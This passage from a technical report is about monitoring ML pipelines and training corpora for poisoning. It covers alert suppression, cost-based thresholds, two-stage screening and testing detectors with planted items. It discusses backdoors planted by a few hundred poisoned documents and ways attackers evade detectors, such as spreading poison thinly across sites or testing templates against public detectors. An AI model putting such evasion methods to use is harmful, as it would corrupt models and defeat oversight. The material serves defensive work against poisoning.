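Part of the gain came from fixing a flaw in the baseline. The baseline rescales all of a day's statistics together to run from 0 to 1, so a change in one can shift the others. Suppose the largest statistic is normally 284,448 and another is 1,993, which rescales to about 0.007. If a fault reduces the largest to 300, the 1,993 rescales to 1, even though its column hasn't changed. GATE avoids this by comparing each statistic only with its own recent history.

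### How far the Meta result applies

The test was small. The first dataset had about five severe failures, so missing one would have reduced recall to 80%. A monitor that caught 55% of failures in the long run would still catch all five about one time in 20. Both datasets came from one company. Neither included Black Friday or Christmas, so GATE had little testing on days like those.

The definition of failure also mixes corruption with drift. A sharp fall in clicks might come from a broken log or from people losing interest in what they were shown. An alert counts as true in either case, though the engineer would need to respond differently to each.

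Failures were unusually common in the second dataset, and Shankar and colleagues say that most pipelines at Meta fail on no more than one day in seven. Precision would be lower in a pipeline that seldom fails. Suppose a monitor has a precision of 60% when 17% of days are failures. By the odds formula, each alert multiplies the odds of a failure by about 7.3:

(0.60 ÷ 0.40) ÷ (0.17 ÷ 0.83) ≈ 7.3

With one failure a year, the same monitor would have a precision of only 2%:

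7.3 × (1 ÷ 364) ≈ 0.02

GATE would be of little use against the rare poisoned documents described earlier, because it scores whole partitions. In a corpus of 260 million documents, 250 poisoned ones would hardly change any average.

In a new pipeline's first week, GATE's alerts seemed almost random because it had too few earlier days for comparison. Shankar and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule, such as the one for completeness, may be more useful until GATE has enough days to compare.

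They report that GATE reduced alert fatigue during on-call shifts, based on a drop in false alerts. They did not measure whether engineers responded to a larger share of their alerts. Naveed and colleagues still list merging alerts that share a cause among the needs of teams that monitor models, so the problem remains unsolved.

### Why the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did worse

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test is a popular way to detect drift, but it raised many false alerts at Meta. Tests based on the Wasserstein distance did much better. Shankar and colleagues explain that the KS test uses only the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it may react strongly when 1% of a column's rows are outliers, even if the model performs as well as before.

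This seems to conflict with the earlier salary example, in which a few extreme values had a large effect on the Wasserstein distance and almost none on the KS statistic. The way Meta stored the data may explain this. It kept the 1st through 99th percentiles of each column and appears to have compared their values directly. The KS version took the largest difference between matching percentiles, while the Wasserstein version added up all the differences.

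| Change in the column | Largest difference | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|
| The 99th percentile rises by 100 and the others stay the same | 100 | 100 |
| All 99 percentiles rise by 50 | 50 | 4,950 |

The second change is more likely to harm the model, but the largest difference ranks it below the first. The stored percentiles also leave out the most extreme values, so an error in one row in 1,000 would barely affect either measure. A team that calculates the two measures in the usual way may not get Meta's result, although Shankar and colleagues say experiments at Google also favoured Wasserstein-type measures.

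Meta's version of the Wasserstein test had to resample the data many times to get a p-value for each column, which made it too slow for datasets with much more than 10,000 columns. GATE skips the p-value and uses the Wasserstein distance itself as one of its six statistics.

### Suppressing alerts that fire all the time

Cloud operators face far more alerts than Meta's model engineers did. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai et al., 2026) describes an internet company with more than 200 systems and 200,000 alert rules. Over 70% of the systems raised at least 200 alerts a minute on average, and some raised tens of thousands a day even when nothing had failed.

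Many of these alerts fired constantly or at regular times. One rule might fire all day because its limit for processor use was too low, and another every night when a machine restarted on schedule. Different engineers had also written separate rules for the same fault, so one problem set off several alerts.

AlertGuardian finds this background noise by adding an imaginary alert that fires every minute. A model learns which real alerts tend to occur at the same time as the imaginary one and which have similar details. AlertGuardian then suppresses any alert whose similarity to the imaginary one is at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering that threshold would suppress more alerts but risk hiding more real faults.

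Yu and colleagues compared this with three simpler methods on nine days of alerts from each of four systems. They trained the model on the first six days and tested it on the last three.

| Method | Alerts that reach a person | Alerts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Severity filter | Those marked as most serious | 84–85% |
| Time window | Those unlike any alert in the previous minute | 87–88% |
| Clustering | One typical alert from each group | 89–91% |
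| AlertGuardian | Those unlike the constant background | 94–96% |

The time window and clustering had high precision but low recall, because they discarded some alerts that engineers had linked to real incidents. The low recall probably makes them look worse than they are. If one fault causes 100 alerts and an engineer sees one of them, the engineer knows about the fault, but the recall for individual alerts is only 1%. Discarding alerts is riskier when two faults cause similar alerts, because the single alert that remains may alert engineers to only one of the faults.

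The company has used AlertGuardian's suppression since February 2024. On a large gaming system, it cut alerts from 300,000 a day to about 15,000, or ten a minute. That is still about 70 times the three reviewers' budget of 216 a day.

AlertGuardian's F1 score for important alerts on this system was 0.92. Even with perfect precision, that score requires a recall of at least 85%:

0.92 ÷ (2 − 0.92) ≈ 85%

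AlertGuardian could therefore be hiding up to 15% of the important alerts. This matters less if the hidden alerts come from incidents that also produce visible ones. The gaming system had 138 incidents in nine days, about 15 a day, so roughly 1,000 alerts remained for every incident.

AlertGuardian then passes the alerts left in each minute to a language model, along with internal documents and records of past incidents. If the model classifies the alerts as needing no action, AlertGuardian sends nothing. Otherwise it sends a summary with up to five alerts, a likely cause and a suggested repair. Yu and colleagues report that this classification is 98% accurate. But if only 15 of the 1,440 minutes in a day needed a response, a program that never sent anything would be 99% accurate.

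The average time to recover from a fault on the gaming system fell from 156 minutes to 21. This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, so other changes may have contributed.

The company also used a set of language-model programs to find rules that raised too many false alerts and propose changes to them. The programs tested the changes against past alerts to check that no important alerts would disappear. Engineers accepted 375 of the 1,174 proposals, including at least 80% of those that merged duplicate rules, about a quarter of those that changed a threshold, and at most 14% of those that silenced a rule at certain times. Merging duplicates is the safest change because another rule still covers the same fault.

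A data team could suppress the daily alert from a column that has been empty for months. But this is safe only if constant alerts are harmless. If a website supplied poisoned pages in every crawl, its alerts could be suppressed too.

### Adding up evidence before alerting

Security teams use risk-based alerting to combine weak signals. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing traffic may each be too ordinary to investigate, but if all three occur on one computer in a day, they may mean that somebody has broken in and is stealing data. The software therefore adds up the risk for each computer or user and alerts a person only when the total passes a threshold.

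Some organisations had reported large reductions in alerts from risk-based alerting, but the evidence was anecdotal until Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues tested it on eight sets of alerts in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026). Their version ranks alerts by a score based partly on what else happened to the same computer around that time, and analysts start with the highest scores.

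The researchers tested five signs that an alert might be real. The best single sign was variety, meaning that several different rules had fired for the same computer within an hour. It had an average AUROC of 0.87. A burst of alerts within a minute scored 0.81, and the severity level assigned by the rule's writer scored 0.72. Rarity scored 0.48 and irregular timing 0.57, so neither was much better than guessing on average. A weighted combination of all five reached 0.92 on datasets not used to set the weights.

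The table shows what analysts would find if they had time for only the top 10% of alerts in the two datasets where attacks were rarest.

| Dataset | Alerts | True alerts | Found by severity | Found by combined score | Precision of combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic, small company | 9,186 | 44 | 28.6 | 43 | 5% |
| Windows logs, larger company | 1,819 | 51 | 7.7 | 50 | 27% |

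The fractions are averages, because many alerts have the same severity. Ranking by the combined score would cut the analysts' work by 90% and miss one true alert in each dataset. But about 95% of the alerts at the top of the first list would still be false, so the analysts might still stop paying attention. Uetz and colleagues didn't test whether they would, and recommend studies with real analysts.

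Ranking doesn't delete anything, so its effect on recall depends on where people stop reading. The public-health reviewers described earlier also worked down a ranked list, and they chose where to stop.

To perform this well, the combined method needs events from after an alert as well as before it, which delays the final score by at least half an hour. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier events, the average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75, barely better than severity alone. The delay would matter less for training data, because a team that retrains daily can usually wait half an hour.

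The datasets are another limitation. Seven of the eight came from test networks with simulated users, and the eighth combined a company's real day-to-day activity with a simulated attack.

A team that monitors training data could add up flags for each website or contractor. Suppose a corpus of 260 million documents comes from 2.6 million websites with 100 pages each, and an attacker has placed ten poisoned pages on each of 25 sites. The example detector, which catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal ones, would flag at least one page on about 248,000 innocent sites. If the team investigated only sites with at least three flagged pages, and the detector's mistakes were independent, it would expect about 390 innocent sites and all 25 poisoned ones:

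25 ÷ (25 + 390) ≈ 6%

That is a large improvement on the 0.09% precision for single documents. In practice, false flags would cluster more than this, because pages on one site often share a template, and an odd template could trigger the detector on every page that uses it.

Attackers can also avoid the rule by spreading out their work. Uetz and colleagues note that an intruder could leave long gaps between the steps of an attack so the risk never builds up. If the attacker in this example put one poisoned page on each of 250 websites, the three-flag rule would catch about one of those sites, and only because two of its clean pages happened to be flagged too.

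## How should a team set its threshold, choose its response and test its monitor?

A team should choose its response to a flag before it sets the threshold, because the response determines how many false flags it can accept. If the monitor flags 0.1% of a corpus and the team deletes those documents automatically, it loses 0.1% of the data and uses no reviewer time. If people reviewed the flags instead, a corpus of 260 million documents would keep three reviewers busy for about five years.

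### When is a flag worth acting on?

Suppose it costs c to act on a flag, and acting prevents a loss L if the flag is true. If the flag has a probability p of being true, ignoring it costs p × L on average. The team should therefore act when:

p × L > c

This is the same as acting when p is greater than c ÷ L. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that action treats the less likely possibility as true. A bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because accepting a fraudulent one would cost far more than annoying a customer. Costs can also be measured in wasted time.

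The next table uses invented costs. A successful backdoor takes 250 poisoned documents and costs £1 million to repair, so each document accounts for £4,000 on average.

| Response | Cost of acting | Loss avoided if the flag is true | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the document | £0.01 | £4,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Send it to a reviewer for five minutes | £4 | £4,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
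| Halt the whole training run for a day | £10,000 | £1 million | 1 in 100 |

At a base rate of one in a million, a flag from the example detector has about a 1 in 1,160 chance of being true. That is nearly 350 times the break-even probability for deletion but slightly below the one for review. Deleting all the flagged documents would cost about £2,600. Reviewing them would cost £1.04 million, which is more than the £900,000 of loss that the poison among them accounts for.

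The £4,000 average is a simplification. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not, so deleting ten of the 250 might prevent nothing, while deleting 150 might prevent the whole loss. A few missed documents may do no harm, but a team can't rely on this, because Li and colleagues found an attack that still worked after 91% of its poison was removed.

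Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. The cost table published with one loan dataset assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same money after either refusal. A data team would make the same mistake if it counted keeping a clean document as a gain and deleting it as a loss.

By the odds formula, a flag in this example justifies a review only if it multiplies the odds of poisoning by about 1,000, but it justifies deleting the document at a factor of only 2.5. A crude filter that caught 25% of the poison and 10% of the clean documents would meet the standard for deletion. However, the example assumes that each clean document deleted costs a penny, however many are deleted, and losing a tenth of a corpus could cost much more than a penny per document.

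### What do automatic filters throw away?

Filters seldom remove data at random. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters that developers use to remove hateful or sexual text from web data. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The researchers chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the figure for a whole corpus could differ.

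Filters can remove more text by or about some groups than others. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, a list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. *Data Caricatures* (2025) cites earlier evidence that the blocklist behind C4, a widely used web dataset, removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language. A poisoning monitor could do similar damage if it treated an unfamiliar dialect as an anomaly.

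How much a filter removes also depends on its type. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), one word list removed 1% to 4.2% of mentions of named entities, such as people. Filters that compare each document with reference text removed 11.2% to 44.6%.

Developers sometimes knowingly accept losing a lot of training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a blocklist for text about AI systems turning against people. Its developers wanted the list to catch all 230 of their labelled examples while removing less than 10% of the training data. A limit that high would produce far too many alerts for people to review, but it can be reasonable when the flagged text is deleted automatically.

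Deleting many documents can have little effect on the finished model's general performance. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model without knowledge related to biological weapons. They deleted every document that contained at least two words from a list, which removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage. The average score on four general tests fell from 56.1% to 55.5%.

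Deleting data may hurt models more when developers run short of text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. When computing power was limited, training on the unfiltered text produced the worst models. But models with at least 330 million parameters predicted text best when they trained on the unfiltered text for long enough.

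Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl could start to outperform training on a common filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 30 million times what O'Brien and colleagues used to train one of their models. We can also infer little from this result about deliberate poisoning. Mohri and colleagues note that someone could construct harmful data, such as false claims in text that looks like high-quality writing, but they found little of it in Common Crawl.

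Deleting too little is also a problem. When Li and colleagues poisoned 20% of one dataset, deleting a fixed 5% left the attack working 97.6% of the time, compared with 4% when their detector set the amount.

### How does the best setting change with the base rate?

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied a cost rule to network security. They assumed that failing to respond to an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. For one detector with five possible settings, the best policy depended on how many sessions were intrusions:

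| Share of sessions that are intrusions | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 15 million | Ignore every alarm |
| Between 1 in 15 million and 1 in 140 | Respond to alarms |
| Above 1 in 140 | Treat every session as an intrusion |

Within the middle range, the best setting became looser as intrusions became more common. At the lowest rates, the detector should catch 60% of intrusions and wrongly flag 2 in 100,000 normal sessions. At higher rates, it should catch 72% and wrongly flag 15 in 100,000.

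A 1998 test with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions provided a realistic base rate. At that rate, the looser setting was best, although only about 24% of its alarms would be real. Responding to its alarms would still cost less than a third as much as ignoring them all.

This seems to contradict Axelsson, who thought that most people would not tolerate even half of their alarms being false. But Ulvila and Gaffney assigned the same cost to every false alarm, however many there were, and assumed that every response to a real intrusion was immediate and effective. If people become careless after many false alarms, the loss avoided per alarm falls and the break-even probability rises. A team that sends flags to people therefore needs a threshold that satisfies both the cost rule and the alert budget.

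### When should a team halt retraining?

For a model that retrains every day, a false halt leaves the old model in use for longer. The click-prediction model in *X-split Argus* lost about 0.05 percentage points of its lead for each day of delay. Suppose that training on a corrupted partition would cost two points for one day. A one-day halt is then worthwhile if the probability of corruption is above:

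0.05 ÷ 2 = 2.5%

A check that catches 90% of corrupted partitions and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones would meet this standard even if only one partition a year were corrupted. It would halt retraining about 19 times a year, and a corrupted partition would be the cause of nearly 5% of those halts.

If engineers take a week to investigate, the model is 0.05 points worse on the first day, 0.10 on the second and so on up to 0.35. The total is equivalent to being 1.4 points worse for one day, which raises the break-even probability to 70%. A team with a sensitive check should therefore keep each halt short, or leave out the suspect partition and continue training on the rest.

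### Screening in two stages

A team can use a cheap, sensitive check on everything and a more selective one on whatever the first check flags. Suppose stage one has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and stage two has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On the corpus of 260 million documents with 250 poisoned ones:

250 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 214 true flags

259,999,750 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 2,600 false flags

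This assumes the two stages make independent errors. The next table compares that case with one in which stage two repeats 10% of stage one's false flags.

| Documents still flagged | Poisoned | Clean | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage one | 238 | 2.6 million | 0.009% |
| After both stages, independent errors | 214 | 2,600 | 7.6% |
| After both stages, 10% of false flags repeated | 214 | 260,000 | 0.08% |

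Three reviewers could examine the 2,814 flags in the independent case in about 13 working days. If stage two repeats 10% of the false flags, they would need about five years.

The two stages are likely to repeat each other's errors when both respond to the same kind of oddness. For example, a word-frequency test and a language model might both flag a page of garbled product codes. A false-positive rate of 0.1% on ordinary documents is therefore a poor guide to how stage two will perform on the documents it receives from stage one. The team needs to measure stage two's error rate on documents that stage one wrongly flagged.

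O'Brien and colleagues flagged documents that contained at least two words from a list, then sent them to a small language model trained to recognise the unwanted subject. Its training and test data included about 75,000 flagged web documents labelled by a larger model. At one setting, the pipeline removed 0.94% of the pre-training documents, or about 11% of those flagged. Some of the removed documents did concern the unwanted subject, so the 11% is not a false-positive rate.

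They also trained a model with a stricter setting of the classifier, which removed more text. It scored 30.5% on questions related to biological weapons, close to the 29.9% for the model with the word list alone and well below the 39.7% for the unfiltered model. It averaged 57.4% on the general tests, slightly above the unfiltered model. The whole filtering process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. This is good evidence that a two-stage filter can be practical at scale, but the target was a known subject that nobody had tried to hide.

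A team with two detectors can also run both on every document. If their errors are independent, the rates combine as follows:

| Rule | False-positive rate | Share of anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Act only if both detectors flag | FPR₁ × FPR₂ | 1 − TPR₁ × TPR₂ |
| Act if either detector flags | FPR₁ + FPR₂ − FPR₁ × FPR₂ | (1 − TPR₁) × (1 − TPR₂) |

Ulvila and Gaffney found that, with two equally good detectors, requiring both flags gave the lowest expected cost when fewer than 2.5 sessions in a million were intrusions. Above that rate, accepting either flag gave the lowest expected cost. Adding a clearly worse detector to a good one still cut the expected cost by almost half at the base rate of the 1998 test. They assumed independent errors throughout, so the benefit should be smaller when the two detectors work in similar ways.

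### Finding one document can expose a campaign

A monitor that sends alerts doesn't have to catch every poisoned document. If a reviewer finds one and recognises its trigger or source, the team can search for the rest. Suppose the monitor catches only 2% of poisoned documents, and each has an independent chance of detection. The chance of catching at least one of 250 is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^250 ≈ 99.4%

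This allows a very strict threshold. If the monitor wrongly flagged one clean document in 10 million, it would raise about 26 false flags and five correct ones across the corpus. One person could review all 31 in an afternoon. Even if the reviewer recognised only 70% of the flagged poisoned documents, the team would have about a 97% chance of discovering the campaign.

The advantage is smaller for fine-tuning sets, where an attack may need fewer examples. If there are 50 poisoned examples, a monitor with the same 2% recall has about a 64% chance of catching at least one.

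The independence assumption is also doubtful. One attacker often writes all the documents in a campaign, by one method, so a detector that misses one may miss them all. Suppose an attacker writes 250 documents from five templates, and the detector either catches every document from a template or none. If it catches 2% of templates:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^5 ≈ 9.6%

If all 250 documents came from one template, the chance of catching at least one would be 2%, the same as the average recall per document. The chance depends on the number of independent opportunities for detection, which may be far smaller than the number of documents.

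TraceGuard, Li and colleagues' detector, tended to catch a whole campaign or miss it entirely. Its recall on the BadCLIP++ attack was 100% in some tests and 0% in others. An attacker who can run a public detector can also check whether it catches a template before posting anything.

Evading a detector in this way may weaken the attack. When Li and colleagues changed both the images and the wording in BadCLIP++ to avoid their detector, its recall fell to 1%, but the attack's success rate with no defence in place also fell, from 87% to 8%. A strict threshold is therefore most useful alongside several detectors that look for different things, because an attacker then has to evade all of them with the same documents.

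### Waiting for more than one signal

A team can also wait for several flags from one source before it acts. Suppose one contractor in 10,000 is an attacker, and the monitor flags 80% of an attacker's batches and 4% of an honest contractor's. Each flag multiplies the odds by 20:

| Consecutive flagged batches | Odds that the contractor is an attacker |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 to 500 |
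| 2 | 1 to 25 |
| 3 | 1 to 1.25 |

If suspending a contractor is worthwhile at a probability of 10%, the team should wait for the third flag. But it also has to count the unflagged batches, each of which multiplies the odds by about 0.2. Three flags in 100 batches are no reason for suspicion, because an honest contractor would get four on average.

Security staff sometimes use an "m-strike" policy, which acts after a fixed number of signals. A three-strike policy that never resets its count would suspend about 77% of honest contractors within 100 batches. A Bayes policy updates the probability that a contractor is dishonest after each observation and acts when it is high enough.

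*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses a third approach, in which the security team chooses how long to wait after a signal. Waiting brings more evidence but gives a real intruder more time. The best waiting time is hard to put into practice, so the study derives a "myopic" policy, a simpler rule based only on the near term. In simulations, the myopic policy performed better than the Bayes and m-strike policies.

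Waiting does very little harm before a pre-training run begins, because poisoned documents do no damage until a model learns from them. A training-data team could therefore collect evidence about a source for months. But a recommender that retrains each night may learn from the suspect data before the next signal arrives. A temporary measure that takes little effort, such as quarantining the source's new data, would let that recommender's team wait more safely.

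Acting on every warning can be wasteful even without false alarms. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) uses a simple model with three system states and three possible actions. In this model, even with perfect detectors, responding midway through an intrusion is sometimes worse in the long run than resetting the system occasionally. Which is better depends on how attacks develop and how well the responses work. For a continually updated AI model, a reset might mean retraining from an older version on data the team has checked more carefully.

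### Testing a monitor without real attacks

A team may never see a real poisoning attack, so it can't measure precision by counting how many alerts turned out to be true. It can measure recall and the false-positive rate separately, as Axelsson's calculation requires, and then work out the precision.

To measure recall, the team plants test items that would be harmless even if a model learned from them, such as documents that pair an invented trigger with an odd but innocent phrase. It keeps a list of these items so it can remove them before training. If the monitor flags 170 of 200 planted documents, its recall on that type of document is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 89%.

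The team can also use the same items to test reviewers, by mixing some into the daily alerts without saying which. If the reviewers recognise 130 of the 170 flagged items, the monitor and reviewers together find 65% of the planted items. Too many planted items would distort the measurement, because people notice targets more often when targets are more common. If nine of a day's 216 alerts are true, adding 20 planted items would raise the share of true alerts from 4% to 12%.

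To measure the false-positive rate, the team runs the monitor on data it has good reason to consider clean. The sample should have the same mix of sources as the real corpus, because TraceGuard removed 20% of a clean mixture but only 5% to 10% of clean data from single sources. When poison is very rare, the team can also count every flag on the real corpus as false. For the example detector, this would overstate the false-positive rate by only about 0.1% of its value. This shortcut fails at very strict thresholds, where true flags may be a large share of all flags.

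The team then recalculates precision for the base rates it might face. With a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000:

| Assumed base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 46% |
| 1 in 1 million | 7.8% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.8% |

Nobody knows the true base rate, so giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations should cover different thresholds and base rates. They reviewed papers from major machine-learning conferences and found that most of the papers evaluated classifiers at a fixed threshold or on a fixed number of top-ranked cases.

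Some detectors report a probability instead of a simple flag, and that figure also needs correction. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. In odds, it is:

corrected odds = reported odds × (true base-rate odds ÷ base-rate odds in the detector's training set)

If a detector was trained on a set that was half poisoned and gives a document a 99% probability of being poisoned, the reported odds are 99 to 1. If only one document in a million is actually poisoned, the corrected odds are about 1 to 10,000. At the invented prices above, the team should delete the document but not pay anyone to read it. A review would be worthwhile only if the reported probability reached about 99.9%.

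The correction assumes that only the proportions of poisoned and clean documents differ between the training set and use, and that each kind looks the same in both. It also requires accurate probabilities. Elkan notes that some classifiers rank examples well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. A team using such a classifier should choose the cutoff from test results.

### What can a sample of unflagged data show?

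Planted items can't reveal attacks that the team never thought to imitate. To look for those, the team can read a random sample of the documents that the monitor passed. If a share q of them is poisoned, the chance of finding none in n documents is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If reviewers find nothing in 3,000 documents, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. A rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 260,000 poisoned documents in the large corpus. By the same calculation, lowering the bound to one in a million takes the 3 million reviews mentioned earlier.

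The method is more practical for smaller datasets. In a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, finding no poison in 6,000 would put the rate below about 0.05%, or 50 examples, which is roughly the number that a simple backdoor needs. Reading 6,000 examples would take 100 hours at one minute each. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the poison they read, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (0.7 × n), and they would need to read about 8,600 examples to reach the same 0.05%.

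Documents that scored just below the threshold are worth sampling separately. Poison is more likely to turn up there than among documents with very low scores, and finding some would be a reason to lower the threshold. But this sample can't reveal poison that the monitor scores as normal.

The rule of three can mislead when a team has already used the test items to design its monitor. If a monitor caught 230 new attack examples without a miss, the rule would put its miss rate for such examples below about 1.3%. That bound doesn't apply to the blocklist in *Alignment Pretraining*, because its developers designed it to catch the same 230 documents it was tested on. A fair test would use examples they had kept out of the design process.

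Even new examples measure recall only for similar attacks. A monitor might catch every planted document with a random-string trigger but miss every fluent false claim about a medicine. Teams should report recall separately for each type of planted item and add new types as researchers publish new attacks.
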